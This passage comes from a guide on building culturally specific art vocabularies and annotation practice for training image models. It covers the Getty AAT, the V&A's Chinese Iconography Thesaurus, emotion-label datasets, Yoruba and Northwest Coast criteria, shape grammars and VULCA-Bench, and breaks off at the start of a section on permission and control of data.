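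Harpring (2022), in *Equity and Inclusion and the Getty Vocabularies*, put the AAT at 477,898 terms. Getty has separate vocabularies for places, artists, individual works and subjects. Its Iconography Authority, with about 7,200 terms, concentrates on non-Western subjects such as the Yoruba deity Yemonja. For Western subjects, Getty links to Iconclass rather than extending it to cover everything.

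Harpring, the managing editor, acknowledges that the older content was often "Western-centric". Getty's changes include replacing "Anasazi", a name contemporary Pueblo peoples do not prefer, with "Ancestral Puebloan". Getty keeps objectionable older terms for searching but marks them "avoid use". Developers who use the AAT to write captions need to preserve that mark, because a program that picks synonyms at random would put the old terms back.

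Other changes affect the categories themselves. *Pounamu*, a greenstone from New Zealand, can be any of three minerals, and Māori classify it by colour, markings and translucency. Getty gave *pounamu* its own record instead of dividing it among the geological categories. The Māori classification may also suit an image model better, because a photograph shows a stone's colour but not its chemistry.

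*Place Names* (Ventura, 2024) describes how Emily Benoff, an intern at Getty, added or revised more than 200 records for Native American reservations and Indigenous sites. The old names came from a US government dataset, but Benoff used sources by tribal communities, including tribal constitutions. She found it hard to fit a disputed history into a form, because a drop-down menu can list two names for a place but not the reasons two groups see it differently. She put some of that history into free-text fields, which a developer could also use for captions.

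### The Chinese Iconography Thesaurus, step by step

The Victoria and Albert Museum in London started a separate subject vocabulary for Chinese art in 2016. The V&A's *Chinese Iconography Thesaurus (CIT)* explains that European and North American museums had often catalogued Chinese objects under Eurocentric classifications because they lacked an alternative. The thesaurus now has 17,419 terms and 12,893 works made between 700 and 1900.

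The editors start with words that Chinese writers applied to art, taken mainly from inscriptions on objects and from historical catalogues such as *Shiqu baoji* and *Midian zhulin*, which record the Qing emperors' collections. A subject can therefore enter the thesaurus without a European counterpart. But the imperial collections are also a canon, and their catalogues may omit subjects that appeared mainly in cheap prints or village textiles.

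The Chinese Iconography Thesaurus sorts its terms into general terms (such as plants and events), proper names, and terms for motifs and themes. The editors arrange the terms in a hierarchy and group synonyms, so different names for one subject lead to the same pictures. Users can search in Chinese or English.

The editors then add associations between terms from different parts of the hierarchy. In RADII's interview *With Ambitious New "Iconography Thesaurus"*, chief editor Hongxing Zhang gives the example of the cat and the butterfly, both linked to longevity. The link comes from a pun, since the Chinese words for "cat" and "butterfly" (*māo* and *dié*) together sound like *màodié*, a word for people of great age. Someone who knew only the English words could not guess this.

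Suppose a museum has a hanging scroll of a cat watching a butterfly. This is how the two systems would handle it:

| | Iconclass | Chinese Iconography Thesaurus |
|---|---|---|
| Visible subjects | Cat, butterfly | Cat, butterfly |
| Link to longevity | The cataloguer has to know it and add the idea | The editors have already recorded it |
| Search for "longevity" | Finds the scroll only if a cataloguer added the idea | Can find the scroll through the link |
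| Search for cats | Can return European and Chinese pictures together | Returns Chinese pictures |
| Possible caption | A cat watches a butterfly | A cat watches a butterfly, a pair associated with long life |

The richer caption could teach a generator to offer this motif when someone asks for a birthday painting. But a particular painter may have meant something else by it. The V&A also has an 1819 scroll by Ji Biao called simply *Cat*. A program that added "longevity" to the caption of every cat picture would probably mislabel some. It should add the meaning only when both animals are present, and a specialist should check a sample.

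The thesaurus would help much less with an ink landscape, because both systems can record the mountains, the river and the traveller. Zhang says the project deals only with subject matter and leaves dates, places and style to the museums' own databases. Better subject labels therefore do little to correct mistakes about style.

### Translating between vocabularies

Researchers at Academia Sinica in Taiwan have worked with Getty since 2008 on a Chinese version of the AAT. They translate English entries into Chinese and propose Chinese concepts for the international version. Chen (2021) explains their method in *Methodological Considerations for Developing the Art & Architecture Thesaurus*. For a new Chinese concept, they collect terms from authoritative sources, write a definition supported by at least three of those sources, and compare it with existing AAT entries. Specialists then review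 the result.

| Situation | Example | What the editors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalent | Steel engravings | Put both terms in one record |
| Partial equivalent | "Hermit" and *yin shi* | Widen the definition or create two records |
| No equivalent term | "Krewes", "retablos" | Borrow the sound or translate the meaning |
| New concept | The Chinese Lantern Festival | Create a record and distinguish it from similar ones |

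An earlier study compared the vocabulary of the National Palace Museum in Taipei with the AAT, and only about a third of the museum's terms had an exact match. For another three-fifths, the closest AAT term was broader. Replacing the museum's terms with the nearest AAT terms would therefore lose detail in most cases, even if every translation were correct.

Partial equivalents are more dangerous because they look exact. The AAT defines hermits as people who live in seclusion, particularly for religious reasons, and mentions early Christian hermits. A *yin shi* was an educated man qualified for government office who refused it, often to study or make art. Such men are a common subject in Chinese landscape painting. If a caption calls one a "hermit", a generator may associate him with Christian monks in the desert. "A scholar who has withdrawn from office" is longer but clearer.

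When Chinese has no equivalent term, the Taiwanese editors usually prefer to translate the meaning. They rendered "retablos" as the Chinese for "altar decoration painting". But they transliterated "krewes", the clubs that organise carnival parades in New Orleans, as *ke lu*, which means nothing to a Chinese reader who doesn't already know the word. For a Nahua shield design from Mexico, Getty uses the Nahuatl word *chimalxopilli* as the preferred English term and lists the literal translation, "toe-design shield", only as a synonym.

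Both choices are defensible, since the Taiwanese editors wanted readers to understand foreign objects and Getty wanted to respect the name used by the people who created the design. For an image model, a loanword has few misleading associations but may be so rare that the model has barely learned it. A translation uses familiar words, which keep their old associations. A caption can include both, and a developer can test whether the loanword alone still produces the right image after training.

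A universal vocabulary can also be unexpectedly narrow. The AAT already had "lantern festivals", but defined them as events in West Africa and the Caribbean. The editors created a separate record for the Chinese Lantern Festival and marked the two as distinct. A shared label would have grouped two unrelated non-European celebrations.

Adding terms to a vocabulary doesn't always fix how it groups them. The AAT listed 19 kinds of Chinese ritual vessel alphabetically, while specialists in Shang dynasty bronzes group them by use. Chen's team proposed dividing them into wine, food and water vessels. A developer who needs broader labels for rare types would find these divisions far more useful than "ritual vessels".

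The project has translated far more AAT entries into Chinese than it has added Chinese concepts to the AAT. Chen counts 34,419 translated entries and 2,990 added ones, a ratio of more than eleven to one. This partly reflects how much the AAT already contained, but it also means that most of the structure a Chinese cataloguer sees came from the English version.

### Emotion labels are categories too

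Some datasets label paintings by the emotion they evoke, and the StyleGAN developers used such labels to control their generator. But viewers from different cultures can disagree about which paintings are sad, and a model trained on one group's answers would treat those answers as properties of the paintings.

ArtELingo is the largest test of this. Mohamed and colleagues asked Arabic and Chinese speakers to label WikiArt paintings that English speakers had already labelled. Annotators chose one of four positive emotions, four negative ones or "other", and explained their choice. For one black-and-white forest scene, the English and Chinese annotators chose sadness and mentioned dead trees, while the Arabic annotator chose contentment and praised the detail.

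People who shared a language agreed more with each other than with speakers of the other languages. Agreement also varied by subject. Landscapes made up 20.6% of the works but only 9.7% of the 2,000 that annotators disagreed about most, while sketches made up 6.1% of the works and 10.9% of those 2,000. Nearly 79% of the works on WikiArt are by artists the study classes as Western, and 0.5% are by Chinese artists, so these results mostly describe how people respond to Western art.

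*No Culture Left Behind* (Mohamed, Li and colleagues, 2024) added captions in 25 more languages to 2,000 of the images. Models trained to write emotional captions in one language did better on other languages from related cultures. One painting evoked disgust in a Burmese speaker and awe in a Malay speaker. But each new language had only about nine annotators, so a supposedly Burmese response could reflect the habits of a few people.

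A newer dataset, *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), adds 1,864 Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indian and Islamic works to 4,928 from ArtELingo. It keeps only works for which a majority within each group of English, Chinese and Arabic speakers agreed on an emotion. All three groups chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the works, and each chose a different one for 20.3%.

Some of this could be noise, since each work had only about 4.5 annotations per language, and individuals within a language agreed at only about 0.31 on the chance-corrected scale. But majority votes should cancel out some individual quirks, so if the three groups had the same tastes, their majority labels should agree more than individuals do. They agreed much less, at 0.088, so some real difference between the groups seems likely.

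The kind of difference is harder to identify. Arabic and Chinese words for "awe" or "contentment" may cover different feelings from the English ones, which would make this a translation problem like that of the hermits. The groups also differed in ways other than culture, since ArtELingo found its Arabic speakers through universities in the Middle East and its Chinese speakers through the technology company Baidu. Students and their families can't be assumed to represent a whole civilisation.

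Current vision-language models are poor at predicting these differences. The best of the 16 models in *ArtECulture* chose the majority emotion 49.9% of the time, and every model did best for English speakers. This is a reason to be wary of datasets with machine-written emotion labels, such as EmoArt, whose labels GPT-4o wrote. *Attribute-Grounded Selective Reasoning for Artwork Emotion Understanding with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) builds on EmoArt but says such labels are no substitute for human judgement.

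The researchers behind *ArtECulture* also tried giving models something like the associations in a thesaurus. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to list concepts in the training pictures, such as "full moon" and "crane". For each concept and language group they calculated

P(emotion | concept, group) = (pictures with the concept that the group gave that emotion) / (all pictures with the concept)

The model then wrote explanations for the most common emotion, and native speakers and two other models checked them. When the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B could look up the relevant entries, its accuracy for Chinese speakers rose from 38.7% to 63.9%.

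Most of that gain didn't come from relevant cultural knowledge. Random entries raised the accuracy to 55.1%, apparently because they showed the model which emotions were common in the dataset, and matching entries from the wrong culture gave 53.6%. The right entries added about nine or ten points over these, which is still useful. This is the most direct evidence here that culture-specific associations help a model, although the task was predicting emotions, not making or finding pictures.

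Developers who need emotion labels should keep every group's votes instead of only the most popular emotion. The StyleGAN method already accepts the percentage of annotators who chose each emotion. With separate percentages for each language, a user could ask for a painting that Chinese viewers find peaceful, and the developer could check the result with Chinese viewers.

### One universal scheme or several

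A single scheme makes it easy to search across traditions. Someone studying cats in art can enter one Iconclass code and find Dutch, Japanese and Chinese examples, instead of searching several separate vocabularies. A single scheme also saves work, because a project can add 50 terms to the AAT without building its own database or website.

Using a universal scheme distorts the tradition, and some of the distortion is difficult to remove. New terms can fill gaps, but they still have to fit under the scheme's existing categories, as Buddhist subjects do in Iconclass. If three-fifths of a vocabulary fits only under broader terms, as in the Palace Museum evidence, making the universal scheme good enough means adding most of that vocabulary to it, and its other users may not want the extra detail.

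Separate schemes preserve distinctions but are expensive. The Chinese Iconography Thesaurus needed a three-year government grant and later private sponsorship, and according to its website, staff shortages may still delay proofreading and updates. Chinese painting has imperial catalogues, large museums and wealthy donors, but a tradition with a few dozen living practitioners and no published catalogue is unlikely to get a similar thesaurus.

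Having a separate scheme also doesn't settle who decides on the categories. The V&A's project is based in London, with guest editors from National Taiwan University, and uses collections in Britain, the United States and Taiwan, but none in mainland China. Zhang attributes this to the pilot's limited time and the project's preference for museums with open access, and he hopes to include mainland museums later. The editors are specialists in Chinese art, so outsiders are hardly inventing the categories, but Chinese institutions as a whole don't control them either.

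Harpring says that Getty's staff are not "numerous enough, representative enough, or expert enough" to choose the best terms themselves, so they rely on about 350 outside contributors. But Getty generally requires terms to have support from authoritative published sources. This protects the vocabulary from arbitrary choices, but it puts traditions that teach by apprenticeship at a disadvantage, because their experts may never have published anything.

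When adapting a model, it is usually best to keep a separate vocabulary for the tradition and link it to the universal ones. The tradition's own term stays in the training label, and a link records whether the nearest AAT or Iconclass term is an exact match, broader or only related. A search for "hermits" can then return paintings of *yin shi*, and readers can still learn from the captions what a *yin shi* was. Separate vocabularies can also share resources. For example, the Chinese Iconography Thesaurus runs on Iconclass's website, and Posthumus has worked on both.

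For a small tradition, a developer can start with a spreadsheet of a few dozen terms, definitions and links, and contribute the most useful ones to Getty later. Before training a model on these terms, the developer should give two practitioners 100 unlabelled pictures and ask each to sort them into groups. If both divide a group that the spreadsheet treats as one, the label probably needs splitting. If they sort the pictures differently, the developer should keep both classifications, because the practitioners may belong to schools that have never agreed on how to classify pictures.

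## Building a vocabulary of form for a tradition

Subject thesauri have few words for how a painter created space or rendered rocks in an ink landscape. Captions about form need terms for strokes, space, line and proportion, defined clearly enough that two people can apply them consistently to the same picture. Many traditions already have such terms, in treatises and in the way teachers correct their students. Someone adapting a model has to collect them and work out which ones describe something visible in a picture.

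### What the usual terms miss

Western courses in formal analysis teach students to describe a picture's perspective, chiaroscuro (modelling by light and shade) and composition. A cataloguer could apply these terms to an ink landscape and write "no linear perspective, little chiaroscuro, asymmetrical composition". The caption would be accurate, but it would also fit many Persian miniatures, and two of its three statements only record what the picture lacks.

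| Usual term | What it describes | What it can miss in an ink landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Whether lines converge and distant things shrink | Whether the view goes up a mountain, into it or across from it |
| Chiaroscuro | Where light falls on solid objects | Whether dark ink stands for rough rock, dense trees or nearness |
| Composition | Where the main shapes are | Whether blank paper is mist, water or just a margin |

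Loose synonyms make the problem worse. *VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert art critiques, treats "light-dark contrast" as equivalent to "chiaroscuro" when scoring critiques of Western art. In captions for ink paintings, "light-dark contrast" could lead an image generator to add a light source and cast shadows.

The usual Western terms are still a reasonable place to start. *African Meanings, Western Words* (Hallen, 1997) argues that scholars can't erase their own background, so they may as well try its concepts on another culture's art and see where those concepts fail. "What does this painter do instead of perspective?" is a good opening question for an interview, as long as the caption then uses the answer in place of the word "perspective".

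### Collecting the terms

The written sources for Chinese landscape go back to the sixth century, when the critic Xie He listed six principles of painting in a text that ranked earlier artists. Most of those artists painted figures, so anyone compiling the vocabulary also needs later writing on landscape, such as Guo Xi's account of high, deep and level distance. Painting manuals like the seventeenth-century *Mustard Seed Garden Manual* illustrate the texture strokes, or *cun*, that give rocks and slopes their surface and structure.

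Treatises are terse, and translators disagree about them. Some read Xie He's first principle, *qiyun shengdong*, as a single idea, while others think its last two characters explain the first two. Working painters can say how they use a term today, though they are often clearer when correcting a picture than when defining a word. One teacher of Chinese painting who tried *InkIdeator*, the design tool described earlier, complained that the houses in a generated landscape were "almost aligned along a single horizontal line", which painters should avoid. Someone compiling a vocabulary can check other pictures for the same fault, even though the remark didn't come from a treatise.

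Students can also help build the vocabulary. In *On the Imperative of Language for Understanding African Art*, Abiodun recalls teaching a course on Yoruba art entirely in Yoruba at a Nigerian university in the 1980s. His students criticised terms coined by scholars who couldn't read the language, and helped find better ones.

### Defining each term by what is visible

Each definition should specify where an annotator should look and what would count against applying the term. Near misses are particularly useful as negative examples. An etching with lines similar to hemp-fibre strokes helps a model learn the difference, while a photograph of a car teaches it little about them.

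| Term | Visible evidence | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hemp-fibre strokes (*pima cun*) | Long, slightly wavy, roughly parallel lines running down a slope | Etched hatching that darkens the side away from the light |
| Axe-cut strokes (*fupi cun*) | Broad, angular marks made with the side of the brush | Flat patches of shadow |
| High distance | A peak towers over a viewpoint near its foot | A tall mountain seen from across a plain |
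| Deep distance | The view passes the front mountain to valleys and ridges behind it | A single row of pale hills on the horizon |
| Level distance | The view runs from a near bank or hill across to low, far ones | A river narrowing to a vanishing point |
| Reserved blank space (*liubai*) | Neighbouring shapes make bare paper look like mist, water or sky | A margin, a damaged patch or an unfinished area |

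A landscape can combine several distances, so annotators should mark regions and be able to give a picture more than one label. They also need to see the painting at full resolution. Guo Xi described high distance as clear and bright, deep distance as heavy and dark, and level distance as a mixture. Whoever compiles the vocabulary should record these tones as tendencies, since a pale picture can still show a view deep into the mountains.

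The positive examples should come from several painters and periods. Hemp-fibre strokes are associated with the tenth-century painter Dong Yuan and his followers, who used them on rounded, earthy hills. If all the examples came from that group, a model could learn to recognise the hills instead of the strokes. The set should include other kinds of hill with the same strokes, and rounded hills with different strokes.

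The finished terms then go into captions. "Chinese ink landscape" might become "Bare trees stand on a near bank, and low hills lie across blank water, in level distance (*pingyuan*). Long hemp-fibre strokes (*pima cun*) run down the slopes."

### Testing agreement and revising

Before anyone labels thousands of pictures, at least two specialists should apply the terms separately to the same sample. Raw agreement is misleading when a feature is rare, since two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, much as the alpha score used in audits does.

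Suppose two painters look for hemp-fibre strokes in 100 landscapes. Both find them in 20 and neither finds them in 65, so they agree on 85%. One painter finds the strokes in 28 pictures and the other in 27, so by chance they would disagree on about 40%. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.40, or about 0.62. With 100 pictures the margin of error is nearly 0.18, so a second sample could easily give 0.5 or 0.75.

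A simple measure of agreement on marked regions is the area that both painters marked divided by the area that either marked. Two painters may agree that a landscape has reserved blank space but outline different parts of the paper, and kappa for the whole picture would not show that difference.

The pictures the painters disagreed on show what to revise. If the painters confuse two strokes, the definitions may need a clearer boundary, or the terms may need merging. If they disagree only about one school's paintings, the term may not suit that school. If two teachers use the same word differently, the vocabulary should keep both meanings under separate labels. The painters should then test the revised list on new pictures, because they have already discussed the old ones.

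### Terms that need judgement

Xie He's principles call for different kinds of evidence, so they can't all become labels on an image.

| Principle | Rough meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Qiyun shengdong* | Spirit resonance, the life in a picture | Judgement of the whole work |
| *Gufa yongbi* | "Bone method" in using the brush | Annotators can mark strokes, but their strength needs judgement |
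| *Yingwu xiangxing* | Likeness to the things depicted | Comparison with the subject |
| *Suilei fucai* | Colour suited to each kind of thing | Colours on the picture |
| *Jingying weizhi* | Planning and placement | Positions on the picture |
| *Chuanyi moxie* | Transmission by copying | Other works or written records |

Vision-language models can easily use the term *qiyun shengdong* without connecting it to anything visible in a painting. Yu and colleagues describe GPT-4o repeating that a Song dynasty landscape embodied it, without explaining how. An expert corrected the response by pointing to the layered mist, the varied rhythm of texture strokes and dots, and the blank space.

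Those three features are good reasons to judge that a painting has spirit resonance, but they don't define it. A mass-produced souvenir scroll can have mist, varied strokes and plenty of blank paper and still look lifeless. If a developer added "spirit resonance" to the caption of every picture with all three, the generator would learn to produce pictures like that scroll when prompted with the term.

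A better record would include each specialist's verdict, their training and the parts of the picture they cited. Specialists can also say which of two paintings has more life, usually an easier task than scoring one alone. These records belong in evaluation or preference data. A caption should state a verdict as fact only when nearly all the specialists agree.

### Asking critics about Yoruba sculpture

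The American art historian Robert Farris Thompson asked 200 Yoruba people to criticise a set of sculptures. Their answers gave strong evidence against a long-held belief among Western writers that African languages had no technical vocabulary for art. Landow's *Yoruba Aesthetics*, which draws on a summary by the art historian Frank Willett, reports that Thompson found nineteen criteria in the answers. The most frequent was *jijora*, a moderate resemblance to the subject, between a portrait and an abstraction. Another was *didon*, which Landow's *Smoothness in Yoruba Aesthetics* describes as a shining smoothness of surface. Ben-Amos (1989), in *African Visual Arts From a Social Perspective*, calls Thompson's 1973 essay on this criticism a classic.

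Such interviews reveal distinctions that an outsider might never look for. The negative examples for *jijora* need to include both carvings that look too much like portraits and carvings that are too abstract. An annotator can look for *didon* in a photograph if the shine comes from the wood rather than the museum's lighting.

Even a common criterion may not apply to every kind of work. Abiodun describes how carvers in the Yoruba town of Owo made *àkó* figures for second burials, aiming for a close resemblance to the dead person. A developer who treated *jijora* as a rule for all Yoruba sculpture would mark a successful *àkó* figure as a failure. Each criterion therefore needs a note of the objects and occasions it covers.

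Hallen objects that studying concepts one at a time produces, at best, an inventory of criteria, and he names Thompson's early work and Abiodun's as examples. Scholars also reach conflicting interpretations of the same word. He recommends studying ordinary conversation to see how terms limit one another. In English, "belief" begins where "knowledge" ends. Yoruba speakers distinguish a similar pair, *igbagbo* and *imo*, by different criteria, so anyone who translated only one of the pair would probably get it wrong. Annotators can partly meet this objection by keeping recordings of whole critiques along with the terms they extract.

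Abiodun holds that the main requirement is command of Yoruba, which outsiders can learn and people born Yoruba may lack. Some of the concepts he discusses are hard to find in a photograph. *Ìlutí*, literally "good hearing", concerns whether a work is alive and responds, and *ojú-inú*, the "inner eye", is the insight with which an artist or critic grasps a subject's nature. Others set limits that can be seen in the work. According to one proverb he quotes, a figure's ears may be long or wide, but ears that shoot past the head belong to a rabbit. The art historian Kathy Curnow replies that knowing the language doesn't guarantee accuracy about works from past centuries, to which all scholars are outsiders. Abiodun answers that cultural knowledge helped him identify an old copper figure as a diviner, partly from its short trousers, which match those of a diviner on a sixteenth-century ivory.

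*Yoruba Epistemology, Art, Language and the Universe of Meanings* discusses the scholar Moyọ Okediji's more radical doubt about whether anyone can comfortably criticise Yoruba art in another people's language. A developer can't resolve this doubt, but can at least keep the Yoruba terms and the original critiques in the dataset.

Photographs can also mislead annotators about form. In *Thompson*, a review of Thompson's book *African Art in Motion*, Armstrong (1980) points out that the jutting features of a Yoruba *gelede* mask look believable when seen from below, but not when the mask hangs at eye level on a museum wall. An annotator working from the museum's photograph might record the proportions as distorted. Armstrong admired the book but thought it naive of anthropologists to expect informants to resolve aesthetic questions that have baffled philosophers for centuries.

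In some places the interview would fail altogether. The BaLega of central Africa judge the sculptures used in the Bwami society by whether they fulfil their function. Landow's *African Attitudes toward Art Objects* quotes research according to which criticism of their appearance is "inconceivable", and celluloid dolls obtained by trade are valued as much as carvings. An interviewer who pressed for opinions on line and proportion would probably get answers invented to be polite. The Yoruba criteria also cannot substitute for those of other African peoples. According to Smarthistory's *Aesthetics and African art*, the qualities that the Baule of Côte d'Ivoire value in a figure include a muscular body, a refined face, and elaborate hairstyles and scarification.

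### Analysing objects from the Northwest Coast

Bill Holm, a non-Native art historian and artist in Seattle, developed his terms by comparing several hundred objects from the northern coast of British Columbia and southeastern Alaska for *Northwest Coast Indian Art: An Analysis of Form* (1965). He used "formline" for the continuous band that swells and narrows as it outlines the parts of an animal. Rounded, slightly bulging rectangles called ovoids often mark eyes and joints, and U-shaped forms often fill ears, fins and feathers. The main formlines are usually black and the secondary ones red.

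These terms suit annotation because an annotator can trace a formline, measure how its width changes and check whether it connects the whole design. A generator that had learned only the motifs might scatter ovoids around an animal drawn with a line of constant width, and an annotator could mark exactly where it went wrong. Analysts using Holm's method can also find regularities that makers never put into words.

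Holm explained in his preface that he could not find an artist trained in the older northern tradition to consult, so his analysis can't show which differences such an artist would have thought important. Ronald Hawker's *Tales of Ghosts* (2003) disputes the wider belief that Native art in British Columbia had all but died out before the mid-twentieth century, and documents artists who kept working. The anthropologist Wilson Duff looked in the same art for meanings that an account of its form leaves out. An annotator also can't tell from a crest's form which family has the right to use it.

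Holm's terms describe the northern style and fit other regions less well. Coast Salish carvers further south organised their designs differently, so a program that checked their work for northern formlines would wrongly report errors.

### Writing rules for lattice windows

A set of rules can describe some patterns more fully than a list of terms can. A shape grammar is a set of rules for replacing one shape with others. In 1977, the design theorist George Stiny published a short one for "ice-ray" lattices, Chinese window grilles that look like cracked ice. It starts with a rectangular frame, and each rule divides a panel in two with a straight line.

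If a line runs between two sides of a panel with *n* sides, the two new panels together have

n + 4

sides. The line cuts two sides in half, which adds two, and it becomes a side of both new panels, which adds two more. A triangle can therefore become a triangle and a quadrilateral, which have seven sides in all. A quadrilateral can become two quadrilaterals, or a triangle and a pentagon. A pentagon can become a quadrilateral and another pentagon. Stiny's rules allow these divisions, with pieces of roughly similar area, but they don't let a pentagon become a triangle and a hexagon. No panel ever has more than five sides.

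A program can use such rules to check a generated lattice for violations, such as a hexagonal panel or a bar that ends in mid-air. The same grammar can produce any number of new lattices for training, without copying a particular window. It can also produce dull ones, because following the rules doesn't make a design good.

Stiny worked from published patterns and described an imagined craftsman fitting sticks into a frame, so his success in reproducing the designs doesn't prove that lattice makers thought this way. The physicists Peter Lu and Paul Steinhardt made a similar inference about Islamic ornament in 2007. They argued that medieval designers had used a set of five tiles to make complex patterns, including a nearly perfect example of a type that never repeats exactly. The mathematician Peter Cromwell publicly disputed this in 2009, replying that the surviving work doesn't show that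 the designers understood such patterns. Neither kind of grammar helps much with an ink landscape, where a painter can vary every stroke. But a developer working on lattices, tilework or some textiles should probably look for rules before commissioning thousands of captions.

### VULCA-Bench

VULCA-Bench is the largest attempt so far to give several traditions their own vocabularies within one dataset. Yu and colleagues collected 7,410 pairs of images and critiques in eight groups. They drew up 225 "dimensions", or topics a critique can cover, such as colour, symbolic motifs or spirit resonance. For each group, they surveyed the art-historical literature, tested the resulting categories on expert critiques and revised them twice with trained annotators. This is close to the procedure described above, although the experts they list are academics, not practising artists.

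The dimensions fall into five levels, from lowest to highest: visual perception, technical analysis, cultural symbolism, historical context and philosophical aesthetics. The last two columns below give kappa for the lower two levels and the upper three.

| Group | Pairs | Dimensions | Lower levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 4,041 | 25 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Chinese | 2,042 | 30 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
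| Japanese | 401 | 27 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Islamic | 205 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Mural (mainly Dunhuang) | 201 | 30 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hermitage (Russian and European court art) | 196 | 30 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Indian | 173 | 30 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Korean | 151 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The pooled scores are 0.80 for the lower levels and 0.72 for the upper ones. They come from only 90 samples in five groups, and exclude the Korean group because its figures compare one annotator with a reviewer. Western art has the lowest agreement on the upper levels, so these results don't support the idea that non-Western aesthetic terms are unusually vague. But the scores only measure agreement on whether a dimension is present. Two experts could agree that spirit resonance is relevant to a painting and still disagree about whether the painting has it.

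Each critique had to cover at least 70% of its group's dimensions, which means 21 for a Chinese painting. The average English critique is 280 words long, or about 13 words per dimension. That is enough to name a texture stroke but rarely enough to say where it is and how it differs from another. The list of dimensions may be more useful than the critiques to someone writing captions.

#### How symmetrical is it?

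Yu and colleagues claim "Cultural Symmetry" for VULCA-Bench, meaning that every group gets the same levels, annotation procedure and quality thresholds, whatever its sample size. The levels come from art historian Erwin Panofsky's 1939 book on humanist themes in Renaissance art, which distinguished recognising objects, identifying conventional subjects and interpreting a work's deeper cultural meaning. VULCA-Bench divides these three stages into five.

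This order fits some Chinese ideas badly. VULCA-Bench puts brushwork at the bottom, with other matters of visual perception, and spirit resonance at the top. But the expert who corrected GPT-4o explained spirit resonance by pointing to brushwork, mist and blank space. Xie He put spirit resonance first and the use of the brush second, so his text doesn't support separating them by three levels.

Yu and colleagues answer that each tradition supplies its own theory for the levels, such as Xie He's principles for Chinese painting and *rasa*, a theory of aesthetic emotion, for Indian art. They also report that the levels become harder in the same order everywhere, with an average correlation of 0.96 between groups. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because correlation ignores how high the scores are and how steeply they fall. If one group scored 90, 85, 60, 50 and 40 on the five levels and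 another scored 50, 48, 38, 34 and 30, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the first group did far better on most levels. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown similar structure but have not formally calibrated the levels across cultures.

Western and Chinese works make up 82% of the pairs. The Chinese team also wrote the mural critiques and the Western team wrote the Hermitage ones, so these two teams account for 87% of the pairs. Yu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to which collections museums have digitised and which experts the researchers could find. For comparisons between groups, they provide a balanced set with 48 pairs from each. This stops Western art from dominating an average, but it gives the Hermitage group, named after one Russian museum, the same weight as all Indian art.

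All the critiques are in Chinese and English. Chinese terms therefore appear in their own language, while Arabic, Sanskrit and Korean terms appear in translation or in Roman letters. Even the Japanese concept *ma*, meaning a charged interval or empty space, appears in one Chinese critique as a simplified character that Japanese doesn't use. Yu and colleagues concede that meaning may be lost, blame the shortage of suitable experts and call for critiques in more languages. Their claim of symmetry is fair for the procedure but much less convincing for the concepts, which start from a European scheme and are expressed only in Chinese and English.

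### Letting a general model apply the labels

Good labels are slow to make by hand. The annotators for InkIdeator needed about 20 minutes to analyse one painting fully, so its 16,315 paintings would have taken about 5,400 hours. The developers instead used GPT-4o mini, a small general vision-language model, and gave it definitions from the literature on Chinese painting.

Painters' comments improved the instructions. At first the model's answers lacked standard terms, so the developers added some, such as "S-shaped composition". The model then applied splashed-ink methods, which belong to the free *xieyi* manner, to paintings in the meticulous *gongbi* manner, so the developers added a note that these methods were common in *xieyi*. Notes on where a term applies are easy to leave out because a painter would hardly think to mention them.

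Three students of Chinese painting then checked the labels on 44 works.

| Kind of label | Paintings checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural symbols | 15 | 39 labels right, 5 wrong, 4 missed |
| Colour | 15 | 39 labels right, 1 wrong, 5 missed |
| Composition | 44 | 12 paintings right, 25 with errors, the rest hard to judge |
| Brushwork | 44 | 21 paintings largely right, 22 with clear errors |

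The model seems much better at naming what is in a painting than at describing how the painter made it. However, the students counted single labels in the first two rows and whole paintings in the others. The nine mistakes about symbols could have affected nine of the 15 paintings, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Each student also checked different pictures, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. Even so, the model made clear errors about brushwork for about half of the paintings, so its labels would make poor training captions.

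Newer models probably do better, and a developer can repeat the check on 50 paintings in a couple of days. Some errors may persist because many *gongbi* terms for building up colour in washes describe what the painter did, and different processes can look similar in the finished painting. One of the students remarked that a single brushstroke could combine several techniques. Terms for process should come from the painter or a record of the work, and the annotator should leave the field blank when neither exists.

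InkIdeator displays the composition labels despite their errors because even a wrong word might give a designer an idea. That is reasonable for brainstorming, but in training data the same mistake would teach a generator to associate the word with the wrong layout.

### Keeping the vocabulary open

A fixed list of terms could freeze a living tradition, especially if a developer uses it to decide which pictures are correct. Holm's book described the formline system, but many artists then learned the system from it, so some later work fits his analysis because its makers had read it. Copyright adds to the danger. VULCA-Bench includes no copyrighted contemporary art, so its examples can't show how living artists have changed the older conventions.

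Traditions have their own ways of handling change. Abiodun rejects the idea that precolonial Yoruba art was static, and cites *ìmojú-mọra*, the ability to respond to change, as one of its aesthetic concepts. *Àṣà*, the word for style or tradition, always refers to a particular time. The vocabulary of Chinese landscape painting has also grown. Early in the twelfth century, within a few decades of Guo Xi's death, the painter Han Zhuo added three distances to Guo's list. Later writers named new texture strokes once painters had invented them.

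A developer can leave room for the tradition to change by giving every term in the vocabulary a date, a source and the schools that use it. Annotators should be able to choose "none of these" and describe what they see in their own words. Developers should never use the vocabulary to filter training images, because the images that match no term may include the newest work. For instance, an ink painter who paints a motorway may need a technique for painting concrete that no manual describes. If several painters start using the same word for that technique, developers should add it to the next version of the vocabulary.

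## Obtaining permission and settling who controls the data

Before collecting images to match a vocabulary, a developer has to decide whether to use a tradition's images at all. Copyright is only part of that decision. Nobody holds copyright in a seventeenth-century Chinese ink landscape, and a living ink painter can allow or refuse training on their work. In some traditions, though, a clan, family or community also decides who may paint a design, who may see it and for what purpose.

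### Copyright and community authority

Copyright belongs to an author, and when it expires, in Australia usually 70 years after the author's death, the work enters the public domain. Parliament of Australia's *The commercial opportunity of protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property* describes ordinary intellectual property as the creations of an individual. But a clan's design may have no individual author, and the clan's rules about it don't expire.

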